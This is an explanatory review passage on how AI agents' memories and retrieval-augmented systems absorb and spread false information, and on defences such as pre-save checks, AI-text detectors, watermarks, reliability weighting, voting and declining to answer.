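*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages at which memory can fail: writing, retrieval and composition, when the model combines the retrieved notes into an answer. In its example, a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. Earlier conversations included a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, and a story about a friend who took it and felt better.

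When writing its notes, the agent might turn the friend's story into a general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and leave out the warning. When retrieving notes, it might find the story but rank the warning too low to include. It might then make an unsafe recommendation based on the notes it has. The retrieval mistake can happen even if every note in memory is true.

Ha and colleagues examined 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given about very long conversations, to find out which stage fails most often. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors came from retrieval. When it didn't, and the system should have declined to answer, 97.7% came from the writing stage, where the system had put invented or overgeneralised claims into its notes.

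The 97.7% figure may overstate the role of writing. The researchers assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, so an answer with both a bad note and bad reasoning counted as a writing error. GPT-5.2 also did much of the sorting, although human reviewers agreed with 93% of its detailed labels.

The researchers' own system, MemGuard, stores facts, events and rules of behaviour separately and records the links between them. On a test of memory errors, its notes scored 89.5% for accuracy, compared with 61.9% for the best competing system. But it answered only 59.5% of the questions correctly, while another system, MemOS, answered 67.2%. MemGuard used a smaller model than its competitors in this test, so it isn't clear how much of either difference comes from the memory design. It also took about 18 seconds to write ten notes, while the others took less than two seconds.

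### A memory that never deletes

Chen and colleagues studied what happens to a wrong note over time. The fact in question was the quarterly revenue of an invented company, which no model could have learned in training. Each run started with ten notes stating the figure, and either one or nine of them had a digit wrong. The agent then repeated these steps 150 times:

1. It read eight notes, chosen at random.
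2. It answered a plain question about the revenue, with no warning that the notes might be wrong.
3. It saved the answer as a new note.

The memory was append-only, so the agent could add notes but never change or delete them. The agent itself therefore wrote every false note after the first ten.

Let *f* be the share of notes in memory that are false and *n* the number of notes. The model's behaviour comes down to one measured quantity, γ(φ), the chance that it writes a falsehood when a share φ of the notes it has just read is false. Chen and colleagues measured this for five open models by counting what they wrote during the runs. Here are the results for three of them:

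| False notes among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 27% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% | 68% |
| 6 | 10% | 59% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false share then changes, on average, by

(chance that the next note is false − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The expected share of false notes in an agent's memory rises if the agent writes falsehoods at a higher rate than the memory already contains them. Each new note changes that share more when the memory is small, because there are fewer other notes.

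Suppose that Gemma has ten notes and nine are false. A random eight of the ten include the true note 80% of the time, in which case Gemma reads seven false notes. The other 20% of the time it reads eight. The chance that its next note is false is

0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.94

The same calculation shows how much the next few notes matter:

| State of the memory | Notes | False notes | Chance that the next note is false |
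|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 9 | 94% |
| After one false note | 11 | 10 | 95% |
| After one true note | 11 | 9 | 51% |
| After two true notes | 12 | 9 | 28% |

Adding a single true note nearly halves the chance of another falsehood, because Gemma then often reads two true notes instead of one. That chance hardly changes if the added note is false. Each kind of note makes more of the same kind likely, which pushes the memory towards all true or all false notes.

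Two of Gemma's actual runs diverged in this way. In both, it first read seven false notes and one true one. In one run, its first note was true, as were 148 of the 150 notes it wrote in total, so only 6.9% of the notes in memory were false at the end. In the other, its first note was false and it never wrote a true one. That memory ended up 99.4% false, the highest share possible, because one of the ten original notes was true and the agent couldn't delete it.

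### Mostly true or mostly false

Chen and colleagues ran this test 220 times with nine false notes at the start. In 39 runs, at most 31% of the notes were false at the end, and in 173 runs at least 51% were. The other eight runs fell in between. The average final share of false notes was 79%, but fewer than one run in ten ended within ten percentage points of it, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular agent's memory.

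The researchers call a run "captured" if at least half of the notes are false when it ends. Gemma's runs were captured 68% of the time and Qwen3's every time, which fits Qwen3's greater tendency to copy falsehoods from a mix of true and false notes.

Which fact is being tested seems to matter at least as much as which model. In one version of the test with nine invented facts, all five models ended up with mostly false notes on the same four facts and mostly true notes on the other five. False notes also captured Gemma's memory in 10 of 20 runs that began with only one false note, although on average Gemma copied a lone false note 3% of the time. This may be because models favour one of two similar figures for reasons unrelated to truth, such as how the digits look. The false figure would then be the favoured one about half the time. The worked example uses averages over many facts, so it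 leaves out these differences between facts.

There is a simple rule for whether a falsehood will spread from a small start. When *f* is low, eight random notes seldom include more than one false one, and the chance that they include one is about 8*f*. The chance that the next note is false is then about 8*f* × γ(1/8). This is greater than *f* if

γ(1/8) > 1/8

In other words, a falsehood should spread if the agent copies a lone false note among eight more than 12.5% of the time.

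Chen and colleagues tested this rule on 36 real facts about capital cities, using another real capital as the falsehood. Each run began with one false note in ten. The rule gave the right direction, up or down, in 353 of 360 runs. But most memories ended up clean and only 19 were captured, so a rule that always predicted a decline could have been right in up to 341 runs. The researchers also measured the copying rate during the run they were predicting, so the rule is better as an explanation than as a forecast.

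Even when nine of the ten starting notes were false, only about 17% of the runs on real facts were captured, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented facts. Models can use what they learned in training to reject a false note about a real capital, as they sometimes do with a false web page. When all eight notes were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

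Larger models did no better on invented facts. With nine false notes at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, or 85% overall. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than half. But an agent with no other evidence has good reason to believe nine notes over one, so this result reflects the starting notes more than the models' judgement. Newer models might well make the same choice.

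### How much depends on random retrieval

Real agents usually rank their notes by relevance instead of reading a random selection. When Chen and colleagues used a dense retriever, the share of runs captured from a single false note fell from 53% to 3%, but the share captured from nine false notes rose from 93% to 100%.

The retriever had this effect because it kept returning the same eight notes. In one check, the selection stayed identical at all 59 consecutive steps, while random selection changed it every time. When the selection doesn't change, new notes have no influence, and the agent keeps answering from the notes that ranked highest at the start. A stray false note therefore does little harm if those notes are mostly true, but later true notes can't help if they are mostly false.

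A note with the right figure and one with a wrong digit match the question about equally well, so a better similarity score wouldn't solve this. In a separate check, BM25 gave both kinds of note exactly the same score and returned the eight oldest notes. An agent whose retriever favours recent notes would presumably behave differently again.

The experiment also differs from ordinary use because the researchers planted the first errors and the agent answered one question 150 times without receiving new evidence. Many real systems delete or overwrite old notes, which could remove the falsehoods or the last true note. The results show how an agent's memory can go wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about that.

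### Early corrections and labels

An append-only memory never loses a true note, so the agent may still find the truth if it searches again. When 90% of the notes in memory were false, four models gave the true figure in only 13 to 23% of single attempts. Over eight separate attempts, they gave it at least once for 63 to 75% of the facts. However, the agent cannot tell which of its conflicting answers is true.

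Adding correct notes from outside is more useful, especially early on. Chen and colleagues added 15 correct notes over 150 steps and varied only the timing:

| When the agent received the 15 correct notes | Runs captured |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Arithmetic explains most of this. Adding 15 true notes to a memory of ten notes, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Once the memory has 145 notes, adding 15 true ones lowers the false share by only about a tenth of its value. Early corrections also change what the agent reads when it writes its next notes.

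Each row of the table covers only 15 runs, so the percentages are rough. The 47% for runs without corrections was probably too low, since 79% were captured in the larger set of 220 runs. But the order was the same in a later test with 220 runs for each schedule and 45 or more correct notes. Checking important facts when an agent first records them should therefore help more than reviewing its memory much later.

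Labelling each note with its author was less successful. The researchers expected labels to reduce the share of false notes when most notes began false, but this happened in only two of the five models. One model's chance of copying a falsehood fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. Labels helped when they were correlated with truth, but in this memory they mostly weren't, because an agent's own notes can be right or wrong depending on what it read. A label such as "written by the agent" might be more useful in a system where outside documents are more reliable than the agent's notes.

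Random labels also did harm. With them, an average of 86% of the notes were false at the end, which is closer to the result with misleading labels than with accurate ones.

### Checking a note before saving it

A system can also check each note before saving it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a method that compares a proposed note with its source text. For example, a note that gives Alice's graduation year as 2015 should fail if the source gives 2012. A model makes five ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well the source supports the note, and the system saves the note only if they average at least 0.7. The check takes about a third of a second per note.

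They tested the method on three sets of notes, half of which they had made false. The table shows the results with the model Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Test | False share of saved notes | Correct notes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter conversations about the speakers | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic passages | 1.2% | 100% |

The first test had 50 correct notes and 50 false ones, and the percentages imply that the system saved 29 of the correct notes and 15 of the false ones. In the second test, it saved about 38 of 41 correct notes and 22 of 41 false ones. Some of the notes labeled false may have been true, though. One was that a speaker named Melanie was into pottery, and the memory did list pottery among her hobbies.

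Losing 42% of the correct notes is a serious drawback, and the trade-off would be even worse with a more typical error rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 notes and 5% are false. At the rates from the first test, the system would save 15 of the 50 false notes and 551 of the 950 correct ones. The false share would fall from 5% to 2.7%, but the agent would lose 399 correct notes to keep out 35 false ones. That might be worthwhile for notes about drug allergies but not for notes about a user's favourite films.

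The synthetic result is very good, but the test was easy. It used only five short passages, and some of the false notes ended with a phrase like "which is incorrect". On these passages the check also improved later answers, raising their average word overlap with the correct answers from 0.47 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversation tests couldn't measure this benefit because the researchers had already put all the correct facts into memory.

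That step also changed what the conversation tests measured. The 34.1% and 36.7% come from checking new notes against the agent's memory, which was certain to already contain the right fact, rather than against the original conversation.

Chen and colleagues tested an agent that saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the notes it had just read. This check helped or did no harm in all five models when 10% of the notes were false at the start, but made things worse in all five when 90% were false. In a later test with three models, the share of false notes at the end averaged between 73% and 93% without the check and over 99% with it. Once most of the notes are false, the check accepts answers that repeat the falsehood and rejects correct answers because they disagree with the notes.

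The two studies are compatible because their checks use different evidence. An agent's mistaken notes don't change the source, but every note changes its memory, so an agent that checks against its memory is testing whether it has said the same thing before. Chen and colleagues used an especially crude check, and one that also considers where each note came from might avoid the problem.

Checking a note against its source won't catch a note that accurately repeats a false source. Zhang and Li also warn that when a claim needs knowledge beyond the source, the model may approve it just because it sounds plausible. The method works poorly when the evidence is scattered across a long conversation, which is partly why it rejected so many correct notes in the first test.

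Lessons from experience are harder to check, since a record of what happened may not show whether the lesson is right. For example, the agent that threw its blocks needed to try placing them instead of rereading its notes. Sometimes an agent draws a lesson from a lucky success. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies this by having a model write lessons from runs whose outcomes were decided by chance, then giving those lessons to a later session of the same model.

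One response is to avoid storing such lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes that an agent keep records of its past attempts, work out a lesson from them when a task calls for one, and discard the lesson afterwards. A faulty lesson can still spoil the current task, and the record of that task stays in memory, but the agent doesn't later retrieve the lesson itself as an established fact.

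## What reduces the harm?

Weighting sources by their reliability has produced the best results so far. In a 2026 test on small collections with planted falsehoods, it raised exact match by 3 to 11 percentage points over the best competing method. Comparing answers from several sources also helps, unless most of them repeat the same mistake. Detectors can now identify text written entirely by a model very accurately, but model authorship is weak evidence that a text is false. Researchers tested nearly all of these defences on deliberate falsehoods, so it isn't clear how well they work on hallucinations.

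### Detecting AI-written text

A search system can help keep hallucinations out of its corpus by running an AI-text detector on each document before indexing it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 36,427 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the latter given only a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

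Pangram charges five cents per 100 words, so checking the 21 million Wikipedia passages from the 2023 GenRead experiment would cost about $1 million. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate in this test and would cost roughly $75,000.

Detectors of model-written text can wrongly flag real web pages more often than benchmark texts. Visokay and colleagues set a free version of the detector Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. It then wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It seemed to react to the templates of some sites. It also missed 28% of the model-written English texts in one benchmark and 64% of the non-English ones in another. The paid version flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages but still missed 29% of the same non-English texts.

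Error rates also depend on what counts as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release and reports very few false alarms when only the label "AI" counted. With GPTZero, the false alarm rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted too. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports that even Pangram often flags human text under some definitions. Detectors are therefore most reliable when a person or a model wrote the whole text.

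Even a perfect detector of model-written text would be a crude filter for errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents. Models wrote 400 of them, 80 of which contain a false statement. People wrote the other 600, 30 of which contain one. Removing every model-written document lowers the share of faulty documents from 11% to 5%, but the company loses 320 sound documents along with the 80 faulty ones. If staff had reworded 20 of those 80 in their own style, the detector would miss them, and the share would fall only to 8%.

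The content-farm articles by Yu and colleagues are an extreme case, because they were correct more often than the web pages they drew on. Removing all of them from the combined collection would have lowered the share of correct documents from 62% to 52%.

Detectors of AI-written prose can miss a model's false claim if a person has reworded it. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram correctly classified the prose of 96% of them as human. Some models can also judge who came up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the model's ideas in 98% of these stories, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. However, recognising that an idea came from a model does not show that it is false.

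A narrower filter would remove only pages that the answering model wrote. In simulations by Druck and Smith, those pages had far more influence than other AI-written pages. Druck and Smith suggest comparing each page with the model's answer to the question, but expect this to be harder than ordinary AI detection. A company could more easily log its system's answers and compare new documents with them.

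### Watermarks, provenance and dates

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text so that software can recognise it later. In a common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours words from the "green" half. Someone who knows the rule can count the green words. For a text of T words with G green ones, the test is

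z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A person who doesn't know the rule should use about 100 green words in a text of 200. If a text has 140, z is 5.7, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The check takes little computation and needs no examples of the model's style. But it works only if the developer added the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Heavy rewriting also weakens the pattern. Like a detector, a watermark can help identify generated text but doesn't show whether the text is true.

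A provenance record lists who or what wrote a document, when, and from which sources. In a company's files, it could show that a model drafted a report from three named documents and that nobody has checked it. It could also show that two pages were copied from the same original, so that a later step doesn't count them as independent. Yu and colleagues propose using such records to flag fluent text with few attributed sources before indexing, but didn't test this. The web has no complete set of such records, and a record can be wrong or get lost when someone copies the text.

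A date cut-off is simpler. An archived copy of the web from 2021 contains almost no model-written text, so a system that searched only that copy would avoid nearly all hallucinated pages. It would also miss everything from the past five years and keep every older human mistake. The date should come from the archive, because a site's owner can put any date on a page. A system could prefer old copies only for facts that rarely change, such as whether a town has hot springs. None of these studies measured how a cut-off affects answers.

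### Checking facts before indexing

Filtering documents by style can't replace checking their claims. Some defences against poisoning measure perplexity, because planted strings of odd words make a text hard to predict. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found that such filters miss fluent planted text. The filters would presumably also miss hallucinations, which tend to be very predictable. Rejecting predictable text instead would also remove a lot of accurate, well-edited writing.

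Pathmanathan and colleagues' defences look for a small part of a document that has an unusually large effect on its rank. One hides a few words at a time and checks whether the document's similarity to the question drops sharply. This makes sense when an attacker has inserted a phrase, but a hallucinated page is on topic throughout, so it may contain no phrase with such a large effect.

A direct check splits a document into claims and compares each one with evidence. Much of the existing software was built instead to check whether an answer matches the documents the system retrieved. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a method that deliberately uses only those documents as evidence. This suits a company whose files are the official record, and it can catch errors the model added to an answer before someone saves it. Like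 the audits of Google's summaries, it misses errors already in the documents. Catching those requires evidence that is independent of the text being checked, as with checks on agents' notes.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways to handle an unsupported statement after a system finds it. Deleting the statement is safe but loses information. Replacing it with a passage from the source is more faithful, but the result may be clumsy. A rewrite by the model preserves most of the answer but can introduce a new mistake.

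If the system checks documents when they enter the corpus rather than at each question, a document it retrieves a thousand times needs only one check. But a web index contains billions of pages, most of which the system will never retrieve for an answer, so it may take less work to check each page the first time it reaches the top results.

### The first tests of defences

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* also tested four defences for a system whose corpus already contains false text: a detector, a warning in the prompt, voting among readers, and longer lists of passages. The researchers tested the first three only on the settings with deliberately false text, not on GenRead documents, so the results don't show how well those three handle hallucinations.

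The detector was trained to separate model-written passages from Wikipedia passages and was measured by AUROC, the percentage chance that it scores a random model-written passage higher than a random human-written one. Guessing scores 50. The detector scored 91.4 to 99.8 when its training passages came from the same experiment as the test passages, but 50.7 to 64.8 when it was trained on GPT-3's versions of Wikipedia introductions. Newer detectors lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar text. The ones Desai and colleagues tested were at most 3.4% less accurate on stories from after their training than on older fiction.

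The warning told GPT-3.5 that a small part of the passages might be misleading. For voting, the researchers split the passages into five groups of ten, had a separate reader answer from each group, and took the most common answer. These are the exact-match scores on Wikipedia questions, where the same system had scored 37.13 on the clean corpus:

| Deliberately false text | No defence | Warning | Voting |
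|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlGen | 30.07 | 32.53 | 33.33 |
| Revise | 27.33 | 25.47 | 30.67 |
| Reit | 23.67 | 23.67 | 29.00 |

The warning raised the score by 8% in one setting, lowered it by 7% in another and made no difference in the third. This isn't surprising, since the warning gave the model no information about which passages were false. Voting raised the scores by 11 to 23%, but required five model calls per question instead of one.

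The paper labels the "no defence" column as FiD with 50 passages, but its numbers are identical to those given elsewhere for GPT-3.5 with ten passages, so the label must be wrong. FiD with 100 passages and no defence scored 42.27, 42.80 and 30.53, which is better than GPT-3.5 with voting. However, FiD had been trained on questions from this benchmark, so its advantage might not carry over to other questions.

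The warning scores also come from a sample of 300 questions, whereas the scores without a defence cover all 1,500. The voting scores probably do too, because they correspond to exactly 100, 92 and 87 correct answers out of 300. A score near 30% on 300 questions has a margin of error of about five points, so the changes from the warning could easily be noise. The gains from voting are more consistent, but an easier sample may explain part of them. The researchers also reported only the best of several voting arrangements.

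Giving a single reader more passages did not help, and sometimes made the damage worse. The researchers think this is because readers rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many others they receive. A false passage written for the question is likely to be one of those few.

### When voting works

Voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose five readers answer the question of what level of vaccine effectiveness would satisfy Fauci. If two of them receive a false passage and answer "50 percent" while the other three answer "70 percent", the vote gives the right answer. With three false passages, the vote gives "50 percent", which is wrong.

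More generally, suppose there are only two possible answers and each reader is right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five are right is

10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵

If each reader is right 70% of the time, the vote is right 84% of the time. If each reader is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single reader.

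Real readers are not independent, because several may read copies of the same page or share a mistake from training. If five readers all rely on one blog post, their votes provide no more evidence than a single vote. On the other hand, hallucinations about an obscure fact may differ, which splits the wrong votes. The correct answer, "70 percent", could then win with two votes against one each for "50", "60" and "75".

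How a system divides the passages also matters. The 2023 researchers grouped them by relevance, which may have put much of the false text in one group, where it could produce only one wrong vote. That could explain why voting helped most against Reit, the setting in which restatements of a single falsehood filled the top results.

### Filters inside a loop

*Spiral of Silence* tested two filters on model-written text that nobody had falsified, so its results are the most relevant to hallucinations. The study repeated its loop of answering and re-indexing, but filtered the search results before the models read them.

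One filter used a detector trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers and kept the first five documents that the detector classified as human-written. The other kept the results varied by measuring how many three-word sequences the top five documents shared. If the overlap was too high, it replaced the most repetitive document with the next one on the list.

The detector and the variety filter both slowed the loss of human-written text but didn't stop it. The detector preserved more of this text, which still made up over 30% of the top five results on Natural Questions after ten rounds. But it lowered answer accuracy on all four benchmarks, by more than 14% on TriviaQA. The variety filter maintained or improved accuracy but preserved only a little human-written text.

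The researchers suggest that the detector wrongly removed useful pages written by people. It probably also removed useful pages written by models, since adding model-written documents had improved retrieval on TriviaQA. If so, a better detector could also lower accuracy. The detector tested mostly removed text by GPT-3.5, Qwen and ChatGLM3, and missed much of the other two models' text.

The variety filter takes little compute because it only counts shared words. However, it doesn't check facts, and two differently worded pages can repeat the same mistake. Druck and Smith point out that similar results can also reflect a real consensus, in which case requiring variety may force a system to include a worse answer.

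### Weighting sources by reliability

A system with information about which sources tend to be right can give them a higher rank or more votes. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple version that multiplies each document's similarity score by a reliability value for its type of source. For example, a blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.40, while a government page with 0.6 and 0.9 would score 0.54 and rank higher. This adds almost no computation. It reduced the retrieval of planted documents, but the test was very small, with a collection of 120 health documents.

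Fixed values for types of source can be unfair to small sites. A tourism portal would probably get a higher value than the Weldborough Hotel's own page, although the owner is much more likely to know whether there are hot springs nearby.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies the idea to voting, with more weight for sources that the system estimates to be more reliable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions as the number of deliberately unreliable sources increased:

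| Unreliable sources | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | 56.0 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| 7 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 55.2 |

Weighting votes by estimated source reliability made no real difference with one unreliable source, but with seven it scored 24 percentage points higher than a plain vote. Perfect reliability estimates would have raised that score only to 55.5, so the system's estimates were already good. A weighted vote can therefore give the right answer even when most sources are wrong, if its reliability estimates are accurate enough. With seven unreliable sources, ordinary RAG did worse than the model without retrieval.

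Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate a trust score for each document instead. People rate some of the documents as reliable or unreliable, and the system spreads those ratings to related documents. It chooses trust scores τ between 0 and 1 that make the following total as small as possible:

- (τᵢ − τⱼ)² for each pair of documents that support each other or come from the same source,
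- (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for each pair that contradict each other,
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for each rated document, where yᵢ is close to 1 for a reliable one and close to 0 for an unreliable one.

The first two terms are also weighted by how certain the relation is. Suppose the hotel's page says there are no hot springs and the blog post says there are. Without any ratings, a score of 1 for the hotel's page and 0 for the blog post fits the contradiction as well as the reverse. Once someone rates the hotel's page as reliable, the blog post's score falls towards 0, and so do the scores of pages that agree with the post. The system then ranks documents by a combined score, weighted 60% for trust and 40% for similarity to the question.

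Li and Chen tested this on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and planted falsehoods for half of them. The table shows exact match averaged over three retrievers and three models. ReliabilityRAG and AstuteRAG are competing methods that compare documents with each other and with the model's own knowledge.

| Benchmark | Ordinary RAG | AstuteRAG | ReliabilityRAG | Trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
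| MS MARCO | 26% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| Natural Questions | 38% | 45% | 48% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 71% | 71% | 77% |

The gains over ordinary RAG were large, and about as large for GPT-5 as for smaller models. The comparison favored trust scores, because that system received correct ratings for 30% of the documents and the other methods received none. Ratings for only 10% of the documents still gave most of the benefit on MS MARCO, and even ratings that were wrong 40% of the time were better than none.

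In one set of tests, most of the gain from trust scores came from using them to rank documents. Using the scores only for ranking raised exact match from 28% to 41%, and also including them in the model's prompt raised it to 46%. The same prompt without meaningful scores lowered exact match to 27%. This fits the mixed results of the 2023 warnings. Telling a model to be careful seems to help only if the prompt also shows which passages are less reliable.

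Computing time could be a problem for large collections. Comparing every pair of documents took 10 to 18 minutes for collections of about 1,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so at the same speed a collection of 100,000 would take almost four months, unless the system skipped most pairs. Each question adds little computation.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work on hallucinations. For two of the benchmarks, Li and Chen put true and false documents in separate groups of simulated sources, so no source contained both. When they left out these groups, exact match fell from 49% to 44% in one test, still well above the 31% for ordinary RAG. But hallucinations often appear in otherwise reliable sources, such as the KPMG report on AI with its invented references. A source's good reputation would make its mistakes more persuasive, and a low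 score for the source would penalise its accurate pages. Li and Chen acknowledge that they didn't test naturally occurring conflicts.

### Checking claims across sources

A system can also compare sources without knowing their reputation. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a model to find contradictions among the retrieved documents and then answers from a large set of documents that don't contradict each other. In Li and Chen's test, this raised exact match by 10 to 15 percentage points over ordinary RAG. The method needs no human ratings, but it has to generate a separate answer from each document and compare every pair. Models that detect contradictions are usually trained on pairs of sentences, so they can perform poorly on long documents that make many claims.

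The method needs enough good documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise similar methods for assuming that the retriever finds many documents that each contain the full answer. That assumption is least likely to hold for obscure facts, where hallucinations are most common.

ReliabilityRAG first has a model answer the question from each document alone, and drops any document for which the model replies "I don't know". This removes irrelevant text but could make things worse in a case like Weldborough. The model would reply "I don't know" when given an accurate article about the town that never mentions springs, so ReliabilityRAG would drop that article and keep the false blog post, which gives a clear answer.

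AstuteRAG has the model write a document from memory, much as in the GenRead setting, and compare it with the retrieved ones. This can expose a false page when the model's own document is correct, but it will confirm any falsehood that appears in both.

### Declining to answer

When the evidence conflicts, a system can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and "I don't know" is worth nothing. A system that is right with probability *p* should answer only if

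p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for a question about a drug dose, the threshold is 90%.

The difficulty is estimating *p*. One option is to answer only when at least four of five readers agree. Under the same assumptions as in the voting example, this would have the following effect:

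| Chance that each reader is right | Majority vote right | Questions answered if four must agree | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 56% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% | 42% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 42% | 21% |

A system that answers only when its readers strongly agree makes far fewer mistakes if the readers are good, but it leaves almost half of the questions unanswered. If the readers are usually wrong, its answers are less reliable than those from a simple majority vote, because strong agreement then mostly means that the readers share a mistake. Asking a single model how confident it is may not help either, since models in Shah and Ozgur's test remained highly confident after reading one false article.

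The small system that Fasolino tested declined 31% of its questions even when none of its passages had been altered. A developer judging whether declining reduces the harm from hallucinations would have to count those lost answers as well as the avoided mistakes.
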